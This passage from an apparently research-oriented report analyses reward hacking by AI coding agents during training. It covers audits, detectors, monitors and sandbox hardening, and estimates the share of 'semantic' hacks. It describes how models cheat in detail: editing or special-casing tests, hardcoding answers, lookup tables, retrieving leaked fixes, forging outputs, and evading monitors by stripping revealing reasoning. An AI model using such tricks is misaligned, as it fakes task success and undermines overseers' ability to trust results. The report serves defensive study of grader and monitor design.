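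Long sessions with tool use were harder to judge. On TRACE and on MALT, a collection of agent runs from METR, the four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the other datasets, and the share of hacks they caught fell by 24.7 to 28.4 points. Quan and colleagues caution that these datasets also differ in length, format and the mix of hacks. The four models still judged 76% to 83% of these sessions correctly when shown one at a time. That looks better than the original TRACE result, although the metrics and prompts differ. Part of the weakness in the original result may have come from how Deshpande and colleagues asked the question.

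About half of the RH-Detect examples are hacks, so its accuracy figures overstate how well a detector would work where hacks are rare. The lowest false-positive rate was 2.2%. If 1% of rollouts were hacks, the detector with that rate would flag about two legitimate rollouts for each hack, even if it caught every hack.

### Random audits

One reply is that developers don't need an expensive check on every rollout, because an occasional audit with a penalty might be enough. Suppose the trainer audits a share $a$ of accepted submissions, each audit exposes a fake with probability $d$, and an exposed fake receives $-L$ instead of 1. A fake's average reward is then

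$$f\,[1 - ad(1+L)].$$

Suppose a grader accepts 80% of fakes on a task that honest work solves 20% of the time. If the trainer audits 5% of accepted work, exposes half of the fakes it audits, and only cancels their reward ($L=0$), faking still earns 0.78 on average. Reducing that to the 0.2 earned by honest work requires an added penalty 29 times as large as the reward for success.

With such a large penalty, false alarms can greatly reduce the reward for honest work. If the audit wrongly flags 2.2% of honest work, honest attempts earn 0.193 instead of 0.2, which is tolerable. At the 35.3% false-positive rate of GPT-5 Nano, the weakest detector in RH-Detect, they earn only 0.094, so faking is again more rewarding than honest work.

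If the same audit covered every accepted submission, a penalty of half the reward would be enough. Auditing every submission is affordable when the audit only involves reading. Quan and colleagues spent less than $5 to run one detector over their roughly 5,000 examples, or about a tenth of a cent each. But a detector that feeds into the reward becomes another grader for the policy to exploit, and their detector is weakest on long sessions.

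More thorough checks can cost much more. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) measured the cost of checking a coding agent's actions during a run. Checking every step cost 3.0 to 3.9 times as much as running the agent unchecked when the agent's own model did the checking, and 2.1 to 2.3 times as much with a small local model. Checks can recover some of their cost by preventing wasted steps. With 15% of steps checked, runs would have to be 22% shorter to break even if the agent's own model did the checking, or 10% shorter if there were no fee for the verifier. The largest reductions observed were 17% and 19%, so sparse checks can break even with a cheap verifier.

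Random audits are better at finding exploits than at deterring them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 accepted submissions use the same trick. If auditors check a random 5% of all the submissions and have a 50% chance of recognizing the trick each time they see it, they will find it at least once with probability $1 - 0.975^{100} \approx 92\%$. Developers can then fix the grader for every later rollout. If only one of the 10,000 submissions used the trick, the chance of finding it would be 2.5%.

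### Fakes that have to be consistent

A grader can also make faking harder by requiring details that must agree with one another. Producing a consistent fake might take as much work as doing the task when the details depend on facts that the policy can learn only by doing it. For example, a policy can't supply a model that performs well on unseen data without training one or obtaining one elsewhere.

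Making the details agree only with each other takes much less work, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's invented figures showed. The altered news articles in *VEX-Bench* start from a true story, so they can keep most of its names, dates and background, and the writer has to invent only what changes the meaning. More detail can even increase the checker's work, because each additional claim needs a source.

Asking for evidence therefore works best when the evidence is hard to forge and easy to check. A complete log recorded outside the sandbox meets both conditions for claims about what an agent did. Many AI research systems don't release even simpler records. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

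Making fakes harder to produce doesn't necessarily prevent a policy from learning to produce them. If the trainer doesn't penalize effort, an elaborate fake that passes earns the same reward as a crude one. Added difficulty therefore helps only if it makes the policy less likely to produce a fake that passes.

### Checkers that improve with the generator

Advances that produce better generators also produce better checkers. OpenAI's code generator and reviewer are the same underlying model given different tasks, and Trębacz and colleagues expect their abilities to rise together. Developers changed their code in response to 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% for human-written changes. The team takes this as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective, but acknowledges that there is no clean direct measure. These rates cover only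 the comments the reviewer made, so they would not reflect faults it missed because it shared the generator's blind spots.

The policy also has an advantage over the grader that general ability doesn't remove. During training it makes thousands of attempts against the same grader, and each fake that the grader accepts becomes more likely. The grader doesn't learn from these attempts unless somebody updates it. *The Verification Horizon* therefore recommends improving the policy and the grader together, and describes a monitor that was updated during training. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent read recent rollouts and added new kinds of cheating to the monitor's list. Across three benchmarks, the average share of rollouts that passed with the help of a listed exploit was 28.6% without the monitor and 0.6% with it, while clean passes rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

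This is a large improvement, but the same monitor classified which passes were clean, so an exploit missing from its list would count as a success. Its patterns also mainly cover access to leaked solutions, which leaves traces such as a search for the original fix. Bad work submitted through ordinary edits may leave no such trace.

Training a detector on known hacks may not prepare it for new ones. Quan and colleagues left out each of their six datasets in turn, trained a small model on the other five, and tested it on the one left out. Training improved the model's AUROC on five of the datasets but lowered it from 0.869 to 0.729 on the sixth, a collection of tasks whose stated scoring rules invite gaming. Training on open-ended examples made the model worse than chance on multiple-choice ones.

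People's ability to check may improve more slowly still. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models an economy in which the cost of automating a task falls faster than the cost of having a person verify it, because of computing power and accumulated knowledge. Firms then have an incentive to deploy unchecked work, even where checking is technically possible. This prediction is theoretical and depends on human checking remaining comparatively slow and expensive. Better tools for reviewers could change that.

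## What share of reward hacking is semantic

Stopping semantic exploits takes more resource-intensive checking than stopping mechanical ones, so it matters how much of reward hacking they make up. The residual share is the fraction of reward hacking that would remain if every isolation boundary worked perfectly. Several teams have published counts that allow a rough estimate of this share, though none designed them for that purpose. The estimates range from about a tenth to well over half.

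### Four ways to count

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of unit. One can count the environments that allow an exploit, the rollouts that use one, the rollouts that earn reward with one, or the reward gained beyond what honest attempts at the same tasks would have earned. Suppose a training run has leaked answers in 60 environments and graders that accept constant answers in 20 others, with 1,000 rollouts in each environment.

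| Unit | Leaked answers (mechanical) | Constant answers (semantic) | Semantic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 60 | 20 | 25% |
| Rollouts that use the exploit | 1,200 (2% of rollouts) | 4,000 (20% of rollouts) | 77% |
| Rewarded rollouts that use it | 1,080 (90% of those) | 2,000 (50% of those) | 65% |
| Reward gained, if honest work would have passed 10% and 40% of the time | 960 | 400 | 29% |

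All four figures describe the same training run. A developer planning repairs would probably count environments. Counting rewarded rollouts comes closest to measuring what training reinforces, and the reward gained measures how much scores overstate ability.

The share of sessions and the share of reward can differ just as much in real data. In the OpenSWE audit by Zarov and colleagues, 24 of the 66 sessions (36%) downloaded from GitHub, and they accounted for 87% of the reward (at an average of 0.58 per session, $24 \times 0.58 \approx 13.9$ out of about 16.0).

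### Environment repairs in Avalon-M1

During the Avalon-M1 training run, Zarov and colleagues audited 10,000 to 100,000 sessions every one to three days and repaired the environments as they went. For each type of reward hack, they report how many environments needed at least one repair.

| Type of problem | Environments repaired | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers leaked in feedback, metadata or error messages | 60 | Mechanical |
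| Solutions recoverable from files, history or the network, or a grader that trusted changeable files | 14 | Mechanical |
| "From scratch" programs that delegated the work to existing ones | 15 | Depends on the case |
| Lookup tables | 2 | Semantic |
| Constant answers that earned much of the score | 16 | Semantic |
| Badly designed rewards | 11 | Semantic |

Some of the badly designed rewards grew with the number of tool calls. Others, in games, were as high for passive or losing play as for active or winning play.

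The table has 118 entries. The three semantic types make up 29 of them (about 25%), or 44 (about 37%) if delegation counts as semantic. An environment with both a leak and a constant-answer problem appears twice, so these are shares of entries rather than environments.

The share depends heavily on how much the entries overlap. If delegation counts as mechanical, the share of repaired environments with a semantic problem could be anywhere from 15% to 48%. It is 48% (29 of 60) if the 29 semantic entries all belong to different environments and every repaired environment is among the 60 with leaks. It is 15% (16 of 105) if the lookup tables and reward problems all occur in the 16 environments with constant-answer problems and the 89 mechanical entries belong to 89 other environments.

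An entry also counts the same however many rollouts used the exploit, so a leaked answer counts even if the policy seldom relied on it. Leaks may be common partly because their causes are common, such as tool results that carried their metadata into the policy's context. Lookup tables account for only two entries, but the one in the C compiler task scored more than four times as much as the best honest compiler. Session counts exist for only a few of the 147 environments, which is too few to generalize from. In SWE-rebench V2, network fetches produced 11 of the 19 full rewards, and on the WebAssembly task, 53 of 225 sessions ended on the constant-answer score.

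The team behind this audit looked for semantic exploits more actively than most. They searched for clusters of sessions with exactly the same score, which usually indicate a constant answer. They also rebuilt the submissions from the three best sessions in each environment and checked what each one did. Both checks could still have missed a program that had an ordinary-looking score and failed only on untested inputs.

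### Suspicious behaviour in Qwen's coding environments

*The Verification Horizon* counts rollouts instead of environments. The tasks came from GitHub, and the Qwen team had removed later commits from the repositories and cut network access where a task didn't need it. An automated reviewer checked the rollouts for seven kinds of suspicious behaviour. The last column below multiplies each behaviour's frequency by its pass rate.

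| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Pass rate | Rollouts that show it and pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible-test overfitting | 30.0% | 51.6% | 15.5% |
| Evaluator-aware patching | 8.8% | 56.4% | 5.0% |
| Searching repository history | 21.1% | 56.6% | 11.9% |
| Tampering with the test harness | 8.3% | 41.5% | 3.4% |
| Looking up the fix externally | 7.0% | 61.7% | 4.3% |
| Retrieving a solution file or patch | 4.3% | 72.3% | 3.1% |
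| Tampering with tests or expected outputs | 3.7% | 47.3% | 1.7% |

The behaviours closest to semantic exploits are visible-test overfitting and evaluator-aware patching, which means choosing the final patch by reasoning about hidden tests or how the grader works. Together they make up 38.8 of the 83.2 percentage points in the frequency column (47%) and 20.4 of the 45.0 points in the last column (45%). These are again shares of entries, not of rollouts, because a rollout can show several behaviours.

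These shares also count suspicious behaviour, whether or not it led to a successful hack. In one example of overfitting, an agent working on a date library noticed that the tests set the default conversion factors, and wrote a separate branch for custom ones. That could be a hack or a correct inference about what the library should do. In an example of evaluator-aware patching, before deciding whether to restore a test file, the agent wondered whether the grader had replaced it. The mechanical entries have the same problem, since an agent that searches a cleaned history may find nothing.

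Rollouts with either semantic behaviour passed less often than the 60.0% average for all rollouts, but the behaviours may still have increased reward. If the policy overfits mainly on tasks it would honestly pass 20% of the time, a pass rate of 51.6% is a large gain. Determining whether they did would require the honest pass rate on the same tasks.

### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark comes closest to an experiment on isolation, because it compares the same tasks before and after hardening. It gave 13 models multi-step work in four areas: data pipelines, log analysis, speeding up programs, and rebuilding datasets from fragments. Each area had six steps, which a model did either separately or in a chain where later steps needed earlier results. The tasks allowed both shortcuts and honest solutions. The grader recomputed the correct results outside the sandbox,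 and the log of commands and file accesses was searched with fixed rules for six kinds of exploit.

The most common kind, at 31%, was sequence manipulation, such as skipping a step and forging its output. Leakage made up 24% and tampering 19%. The other three kinds, which are gaming a parser or proxy measure, tailoring the work to visible checks, and disrupting the evaluation, made up the remaining 26%. These percentages are slightly uncertain because the paper's text ranks leakage second, while a figure caption ranks tampering second. If leakage and tampering are mechanical and everything else is semantic, the semantic share is 57%. That is probably too high, because it includes crashing a grader, which is not semantic, and forging files, which may depend on leaked information.

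In one respect, this estimate of the semantic share is too low. When a run triggers several rules, its primary category is the one highest on a fixed list, with tampering at the top and tailoring to visible checks at the bottom. A run that edits the benchmark script and also hardcodes its answers therefore counts primarily as tampering.

Hardening reduced the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after). The hardening combined four measures, which Thaman also tested one at a time, so the $0.8/6.5 \approx 12\%$ that remained is not necessarily the residual share.

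| Measure | Exploit rate | Part of the original rate left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 100% |
| Reduced file access | 4.1% | 63% |
| Randomized intermediate outputs | 5.2% | 80% |
| Hardened evaluation boundaries | 3.8% | 58% |
| Step verification | 4.4% | 68% |
| All four | 0.8% | 12% |

The 12% that remained under all four measures may be too low an estimate of the semantic share, because two of the measures also remove some semantic exploits. Step verification recomputes intermediate results, so the grader rejects more bad work, and the hardened boundaries combine protected files with stricter parsing of submissions. Reduced file access is the closest to pure isolation, and it left 63%. That estimate may be too high, because reduced file access did not include all the protection in the hardened boundaries.

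Even 12% to 63% isn't a safe range. The exploit rate includes attempts that earned nothing, so some of the remaining 0.8% may be blocked mechanical attempts. The rules can also miss exploits, especially semantic ones, which need not involve opening a forbidden file. Thaman manually reviewed 50 runs that the rules had not flagged and found no missed exploits. That sounds reassuring, but a sample of 50 with none is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with exploits in up to $1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 5.8\%$ of unflagged runs. At that rate, the rules would have missed exploits in another 5.4% of all runs, almost as many as they found. If all of these were semantic and survived hardening, the residual share would be

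$$\frac{0.8 + 5.4}{6.5 + 5.4} \approx 52\%.$$

The mix also varies by model. Tampering was the most common category for o3, sequence manipulation for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and leakage for GPT-4o. Any average over the 13 models depends on which ones Thaman included.

### OWE-Bench

Mechanical exploits were unlikely to succeed in OWE-Bench, Cole and colleagues' collection of 26 long engineering tasks. An offline verifier collects only the declared files and runs its own clean copy of the checking code. Agents can search the web only through a snapshot from before the tasks' release. In the 38 trials where agents attempted exploits, no agent raised its score by tampering with the grader, and attempts to recover hidden answers also failed.

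Seventeen of the 38 attempts (45%) exploited the task itself. In seven of them, Gemini 4 Argon wrote fast paths for the public test functions of MicroPython, a small version of Python, and failed the hidden checks. In the other ten, agents were supposed to write a program that turns unfamiliar drawings into three-dimensional models, but their programs used the part's name to choose a stored model from the public examples. In another four attempts, agents renamed unchanged starter code to get past a check on submissions. Counting those as semantic too gives 21 of 38 (55%). Cole and colleagues regard the stored-model attempts as the least clear-cut, and leaving out those ten reduces the share to 11 of 28 (39%).

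Only eight attempts earned any reward. Six used stored models, and the other two kept scratch memory outside the permitted workspace, which a boundary could have prevented. The semantic share is therefore 75% if the stored-model attempts are included and zero if they are not. Eight attempts are too few to make either figure reliable.

The audit counts an attempt only if the agent's commands show that it was pursuing the score without doing the intended work. It records false claims of success and ambiguous cases of specification gaming separately. That rule is sensible for finding cheats, but this report's definition of semantic exploits also includes bad work that a grader accepts by mistake. On the 21 tasks that allowed the comparison, Cole and colleagues found that models scored an average of 18 points higher on cases they could test against than on hidden ones. Removing the rewards from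 deliberate exploits lowered each model's average by at most 0.13 points.

If a trainer rewarded scores on the visible cases, much of that 18-point gap would be reward for faulty work, although some hidden cases differ from the visible ones by design. Counting that work as semantic exploitation would bring the semantic share close to 100%, because it would far outweigh the deliberate exploits of either kind.

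### Retrieved fixes in Cursor's audit

Jain's audit for Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, covers mechanical exploits almost exclusively. An auditing agent read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software problems, and judged whether the model had retrieved the known fix in each. The model had found the fix on the public web in 57% of the attempts and had taken it from the repository's history in 9%. Among successful attempts, it had retrieved the fix in 63%.

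The remaining 37% weren't necessarily honest or correct, because the auditor didn't check whether the patches solved the problem. The 37% is therefore not the residual share, which can't be calculated from the audit.

Jain's comparison with a stricter environment does help to separate the units. Without later history or general internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Retrieval had occurred in 63% of its passes, but the drop was only $14.1/87.1 \approx 16\%$ of them. The model could apparently solve many of the problems whose fixes it had looked up. (The strict environment may also have blocked some legitimate research, in which case retrieval accounts for even less of the drop.)

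To get a semantic share, one would also need to know how many of the passes in the strict environment were for bad work. Treat the 14.1 points as undeserved passes due to missing isolation, and let $x$ be the fraction of the remaining 73.0 points that the tests wrongly accepted. The semantic share of undeserved passes is then

$$\frac{73.0x}{73.0x + 14.1}.$$

The semantic share is 9% if the tests wrongly accepted 2% of those passes, 34% if they accepted 10%, and 61% if they accepted 30%. The gap between the two environments also depends on the model. On the same benchmark, it was under 1 point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20.7 points for Cursor's Composer 2.5, so the two models' semantic shares would differ even with the same $x$.

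### When tasks or prompts invite hacking

Some studies make hacking more frequent so there is more to classify. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, changed the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradicted the written specification. One version has a single test that expects the wrong value, and the other has two tests that require incompatible results. The instructions tell the model to follow the specification and stop if the tests are wrong, so any pass involves cheating.

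The models cheated by editing the tests, returning an object that counts as equal to anything, counting how often the tests called a function and changing the answer accordingly, or recognizing particular test inputs and returning what the tests expected. On real repositories with incompatible tests, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats, which leaves at most 21% for the other strategies. GPT-5 and o3 used each of these four strategies in more than 14% of their cheats, so between 42% and 86% of their cheats did not rely on editing tests.

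The mix of exploits also changed with the task. When only one test was wrong, OpenAI's models mostly recognized the test inputs, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder still mostly edited the tests.

As with hardcoded answers, whether the other three strategies count as semantic depends on whether the builders could have hidden the tests. Hiding them reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, so depending on how these cheats are classified, the semantic share could be near zero or, for GPT-5 and o3, above half.

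A much larger collection of deliberate hacks points towards semantic exploits. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three models to look for ways to pass the checks on 1,860 command-line tasks from public benchmarks without doing the work. They confirmed exploits in 331 tasks and collected 3,632 successful hacks. An LLM-assisted classification gave each hack one or more labels. The most common was "hollow implementation" (2,243 hacks), for programs that pass every test but contain no real logic. The next most common were for fabricated outputs (1,071) and for meeting the letter of the specification but not its intent (849).

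The clearly mechanical labels are reading the checker's source or answer keys (529), replacing programs or system tools (428), altering shared files or other inputs (322), and manipulating timers or scores (236). They add up to 1,515, so at most 1,515 hacks have a mechanical label and at least $3{,}632 - 1{,}515 = 2{,}117$ hacks, or 58%, have none. Unlike a simple share of labels, this calculation allows for hacks with several labels, but it depends on the labels being complete. For example, a hollow program might also have relied on information that a boundary could have withheld, but not have been labeled for it.

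The 58% figure measures what three capable models do when told to beat exploitable checks. A policy in training isn't given that instruction, and it might use an easy leak rather than write a program that passes without doing the task. But these hacks all passed, and they came from nearly a fifth of the tasks examined, so weak checks are clearly common in public environments.

### Why audits find more mechanical exploits

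An audit is likely to miss more semantic exploits than mechanical ones, because bad work submitted through ordinary edits may leave no distinctive command in the log.

Some audits exclude semantic exploits by definition. Gui's study counts only attempts to recover the answer, so the semantic share it measures would be zero whatever the models did.

An audit that covers both kinds of reward hacking may still measure them inconsistently. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, an August 2026 study of coding agents, used a review of the submitted code to find answers fitted to known test cases and a separate audit to find edited test files. It counts every edit to the tests as reward hacking, including some by agents that also produced a correct answer. Such a rule can overstate the mechanical share if the goal is to count undeserved rewards.

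LLM monitors may be better at spotting exploits that look suspicious than those that resemble ordinary work. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score hacks with the models' reasoning included, then again after rewriting the reasoning to remove any mention of hacking. Detection fell overall, and it fell most for trivially simple methods that happened to pass and for solutions that exploited loopholes in the specification. When they removed all the agent's commentary, the share of hacks caught at a 5% false-alarm rate fell from 82% to 44%. Zhong and colleagues found that monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheating on short programming problems but 42% to 65% on real repositories.

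The effect of uneven detection is easy to calculate. Suppose an audit detects a fraction $d_m$ of mechanical exploits and $d_s$ of semantic ones, with no false alarms. If the observed semantic share is $r$, the true share $s$ satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{r}{1-r} \cdot \frac{d_m}{d_s}.$$

| Observed semantic share | True share if mechanical exploits are twice as likely to be found | True share if they are five times as likely |
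|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 41% |
| 25% | 40% | 63% |
| 45% | 62% | 80% |

Nobody has measured $d_m/d_s$ for the audits above, so these are not corrected estimates. False alarms could instead make the observed semantic share too high, for example if a reviewer mistakes sensible use of the visible tests for overfitting.

### Is there a defensible range?

Several of the figures for coding tasks fall between a quarter and a half, including 25% to 37% of the Avalon-M1 entries, 45% to 47% in Qwen's table, and 45% of the attempts in OWE-Bench. The agreement is probably a coincidence. Avalon-M1's figure counts environments that needed repairs, many with open leaks. The other two come from already hardened environments, where isolation had blocked many mechanical exploits or made them less rewarding.

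That difference matters because the residual share is the hacking that would survive isolation divided by all the hacking that occurred before it. Suppose a training run has 75 mechanical exploits and 25 semantic ones, so its residual share is 25%. If better boundaries stop 90% of the mechanical exploits and nothing else changes, 7.5 mechanical and 25 semantic exploits remain. An audit would then find a semantic share of 77%.

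The semantic share also depends on the kind of task. These counts come mainly from coding and other technical tasks, where the policy has files, tools and often a network to exploit. When a policy only writes an answer for an LLM judge to score, it has little opportunity for mechanical exploits, so nearly all its reward hacking will be semantic. If half of a developer's reward hacks came from such tasks and half from coding tasks with a semantic share of 25%, the overall share would be about 63%.

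This evidence therefore does not support a numerical range for the semantic share of reward hacking as a whole. "A quarter to a half" fairly describes the share in several audits of technical tasks, but it is not a statistical estimate. The true share on those tasks is more likely to be above the audited figures than below them, because audits tend to miss semantic exploits and most exclude accepted mistakes. The share is also hard to dismiss as negligible. Constant answers alone required repairs in 16 of Avalon-M1's 147 environments, and the benchmark tasks in *Terminal Wrench* yielded more than 2,000 successful hacks without a mechanical label.

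### A study that would measure it

A better study would start with a random sample of rewarded rollouts from a real training run, covering tasks graded by tests, rubrics and LLM judges. Sampling only rollouts flagged by a monitor would leave out any reward hacking the monitor missed.

People who know the task would then decide whether each piece of work met the task's intent, without seeing the monitor's verdict. They could use fresh tests, but they would also have to read or use the work. LLM judges alone wouldn't be enough. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair broken online services, used an LLM judge to look for reward hacking, including temporary recoveries passed off as lasting repairs. In some cases, its frontier judges agreed poorly with one another. At least two people should therefore review each rollout, and the study should report how often they disagreed.

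For each undeserved reward, the researchers would grade the same submission again with the original grader in a clean container. If it failed, the exploit was mechanical. If it passed, they would trace the information behind it through the log and rerun the task with any doubtful source removed. They would record evidence of intent separately, so that readers could calculate the share with or without honest mistakes. The study should also count suspicious attempts, clear exploits and exploits that earned reward separately, as *Incident-Arena* does.

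Random sampling requires reviewing many rollouts when hacks are rare. Estimating the semantic share to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 96 confirmed hacks. To find that many, reviewers would have to examine about 960 rewarded rollouts if one in ten is a hack, and about 4,800 if one in fifty is.

A monitor can reduce the amount of reviewing needed if the researchers also sample the rollouts it doesn't flag. Suppose it flags 500 of 10,000 rewarded rollouts, and reviewers examine 250 of the flagged ones and 500 of the others. Each flagged rollout in the sample represents 2 rollouts, and each unflagged one represents 19. Say the flagged sample contains 150 mechanical and 50 semantic exploits, and the unflagged sample contains 5 exploits, all semantic. The estimated totals are 300 mechanical exploits and $100 + 95 = 195$ semantic ones, for a semantic share of 39%. The flagged rollouts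 alone would have given 25%. If the unflagged sample had contained 10 semantic exploits instead of 5, the estimate would be 49%, so most of the extra reviewing should go to unflagged rollouts.

To measure the reward gained, the researchers would also run the same version of the policy on the same tasks under strict isolation. The grader would have to accept exactly the same submissions in both conditions, unlike in Thaman's hardening experiment. Comparing the two conditions would show how much undeserved reward that policy still earns under isolation. A policy trained under isolation from the start might behave differently, and testing that would take a separate training run.

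## What closing the mechanical routes does to the rest

Isolation can't block semantic exploits, but it could still make them more or less common. A policy that can no longer download a fix or plant a reward file might use its attempts to do the task or to look for bad work that the grader accepts.

### Substitution and plain removal

When its mechanical exploits are blocked, a policy may go back to doing the task (plain removal) or switch to semantic exploits (substitution). Suppose 1,000 rollouts contain 150 mechanical and 50 semantic exploits, and better boundaries then stop 140 of the mechanical ones.

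| | Before | After, with plain removal | After, if half of the blocked rollouts substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical exploits | 150 | 10 | 10 |
| Semantic exploits | 50 | 50 | 120 |
| Other rollouts | 800 | 940 | 870 |
| Semantic share of exploits | 25% | 83% | 92% |

Plain removal alone raises the semantic share to 83%. Substitution raises it only a little further, although the number of semantic exploits more than doubles. A rising share is therefore poor evidence of substitution, and an audit has to count semantic exploits per rollout instead. If there are $S$ of them before the repair and $S'$ after it, and the repair stops $\Delta M$ mechanical exploits, the substitution rate is

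$$\sigma = \frac{S' - S}{\Delta M},$$

which is $70/140 = 0.5$ in the last column. This assumes that nothing else changes between the two counts. In a real training run the policy keeps changing, so a fair comparison needs a second run in which the route stays open.

### What training favours once a route closes

Suppose on one task honest work passes 30% of the time, a leaked answer passes 100% of the time, and a semantic exploit passes 50% of the time. The policy uses the leak in 60% of its rollouts, works honestly in 30%, and uses the semantic exploit in 10%. The average reward is 0.74 while the leak is open and 0.14 just after it closes.

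| Kind of attempt | Advantage with the leak open | Advantage with the leak closed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answer | +0.26 | −0.14 |
| Honest work | −0.44 | +0.16 |
| Semantic exploit | −0.24 | +0.36 |

While the leak is open, training makes the semantic exploit rarer, because the leak earns more. Closing the leak makes both the semantic exploit and honest work more common. The semantic exploit scores 0.2 higher than honest work in both columns, so closing the leak doesn't change which of the two eventually prevails. If honest work passed 60% of the time instead of 30%, it would score higher than the exploit.

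In this simple picture, substitution happens on tasks where the available fakes pass more often than the policy's honest attempts, and plain removal happens on the rest. A single training run can easily include both kinds of task.

### Displacement in Avalon-M1

Zarov and colleagues report that closing one route often moved a hack to another route instead of removing it. In their main example, the audit, 24 of 66 sessions fetched the repository or the fix from GitHub after the team had cleaned the Git history, and both of those routes are mechanical. In their other example, the C compiler task, renaming variables was meant to defeat lookup tables, but an agent built a table that ignored names, and both kinds of table are semantic exploits. Neither example shows a move from mechanical exploits to semantic ones.

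The GitHub case isn't a reliable measure of displacement either. The team gives no count of downloads from before the clean-up, so some of the 24 sessions might have used GitHub anyway.

Still, the audit gives a hint about what could happen once the network is closed too. The sessions that fetched nothing had an average reward of 0.05. If that is roughly what honest work earns on these tasks, a semantic exploit only has to pass more than one time in twenty to beat it. (The comparison is rough, because the sessions with downloads may have had easier tasks.)

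The C compiler task also comes close to a real example of substitution. If a boundary stopped an agent's compiled programs from calling gcc, the agent could well store gcc's outputs in a table instead, but Zarov and colleagues don't report that one trick led to the other.

Hardening can also encourage substitution by accident. Some of the Avalon-M1 repairs blocked honest builds, and the team warns that a false zero has the same effect in training as a real failure. In the arithmetic above, false zeros lower the pass rate of honest work but not that of a fake, unless the same check also catches the fake. Zarov and colleagues therefore measure new checks on real rollouts before letting them block anything.

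### Evidence that blocked models do the task

In Thaman's benchmark, hardening removed most exploits but lowered task success by only 0.4 points. Success would have fallen by 5.7 points if every run that lost its exploit had succeeded before and failed afterwards. So the models apparently did not need most of these exploits.

This is weaker evidence for plain removal than it looks. Thaman's grader recomputes the results outside the sandbox, so a run with forged figures already counted as a failure before the hardening. Blocking an exploit could have lowered the success rate only if the exploit produced correct answers, as copying identifiers from the grader's index does. The models' weights were also fixed, so the experiment shows what a model does when it finds a route closed, but not what it would learn from thousands of rewarded attempts in the hardened environment.

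Qwen's behaviour monitor is better evidence on that point, because the team used it during training. When a rollout's log matches a pattern on the monitor's list, the trainer penalizes the tokens involved. Like a barrier, the penalty stops the route from earning reward, though the model can still take it. *The Verification Horizon* compares models trained with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench. It counts a pass as hacked if the pass triggers the monitor and as clean otherwise.

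| Benchmark | Clean passes, without → with | Hacked passes, without → with | All passes, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 54.0% → 50.4% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.8% → 61.1% |

On average, hacked passes fell by 28.0 points and clean passes rose by 20.3, offsetting nearly three quarters of the loss. The share of all rollouts, passing or not, that triggered the monitor fell from 37.8% to 1.3%, so by then the policy rarely attempted hacks. Without the monitor, clean passes dropped sharply late in training, sometimes while the overall pass rate stayed high. Part of the monitor's benefit probably came from preventing that decline.

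### What a monitor of information access misses

Whether the Qwen result shows plain removal depends on what the clean passes contain. The monitor checks mainly for leaks, so it would normally count a patch that special-cases the visible tests as clean, and substitution would look the same as honest improvement.

Suppose every clean pass without the monitor was good work. For substitution to explain away the result, meaning that the monitored model did no more good work than the unmonitored one, the tests would have to have wrongly accepted at least $20.3/60.5 \approx 34\%$ of the monitored model's clean passes.

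That seems high but not absurd. In the Qwen team's review of training rollouts, about a quarter of all passes (15.5 of 60.0 points) came from rollouts that overfitted to visible tests. Many of those patches may have been fine, and the review covered different tasks and possibly a different version of the model. Most of the gain is probably real, and some unknown part of it is probably semantic.

The reviewing agent that updates the monitor's list could notice bad patches as well as leaks, but to do that it would have to judge whether a patch solves the problem, which is much harder than spotting a visit to the original fix.

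### Hardening until a hack agent finds nothing

Xiaomi kept repairing its environments until its hack agent could no longer exploit any of them. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, the agent started with exploits from early experiments, such as recovering a fix from a cache or a preinstalled copy of the project, and found many others that the team had never seen in training.

This is a good stopping rule for leaks, but it depends on how good the searcher is. A policy at Xiaomi's scale makes about 25,000 attempts per training step and improves as it trains, so it may find leaks that the hack agent missed. The team expected this and kept auditing rollouts throughout training. The reported ceiling of 2% on confirmed hacks would still allow up to about 500 per step.

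The rule is also much less informative about semantic exploits. Xiaomi responded to the hack agent's findings with more cleaning and tighter access, but neither would stop a bad patch made through ordinary edits.

Separate audits at Xiaomi found such patches. Policies trained without the online grader, which compares the patches in each group of rollouts, increasingly wrote code that was more likely to pass but that a maintainer would dislike. They added branches for compatibility problems that might not exist, swallowed errors, loosened validation, and changed configuration to suit the evaluation.

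This is the closest thing to substitution in the published evidence, but it has no control. Nobody trained the same policy in leaky environments to see whether it would have written fewer of these workarounds. They may accumulate whenever training optimizes hard for a test score, whether or not the environment leaks. Some may also appear in patches that do fix the bug, in which case they are poor craftsmanship rather than exploits.

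Policies trained with the online grader tended to write smaller and more precise patches. The grader ranks the passing patches in a group and gives each a quality factor $f_i$ of at most 1. The trainer multiplies each passing patch's advantage by its factor, then scales these advantages up so that their total stays the same. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts pass, each with an advantage of 0.75, and two have a factor of 1 and two a factor of 0.5. The better two end up with an advantage of 1.0 each and the other two with 0.5 each. A workaround that passes is still reinforced, but less than a better patch in the same group. If all four passing patches use equally bad workarounds, their advantages don't change.

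### Harder tasks with the same exploits

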